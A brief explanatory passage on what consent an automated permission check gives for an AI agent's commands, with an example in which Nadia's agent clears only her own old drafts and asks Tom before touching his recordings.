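When an automated check lets a command through, Nadia has at most agreed in advance to let the system decide about that kind of action, as a patient might leave the details to her surgeon. She hasn't agreed to the command itself. Agreeing in advance can be a good way to authorize routine work on her own files, provided she knows she has done it. For high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

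Under this scheme, Nadia's agent would put her old drafts in the bin, leave the recordings where they are, and message Tom to ask whether he still needs them. He may not answer until Monday, and the folder will stay nearly full over the weekend.
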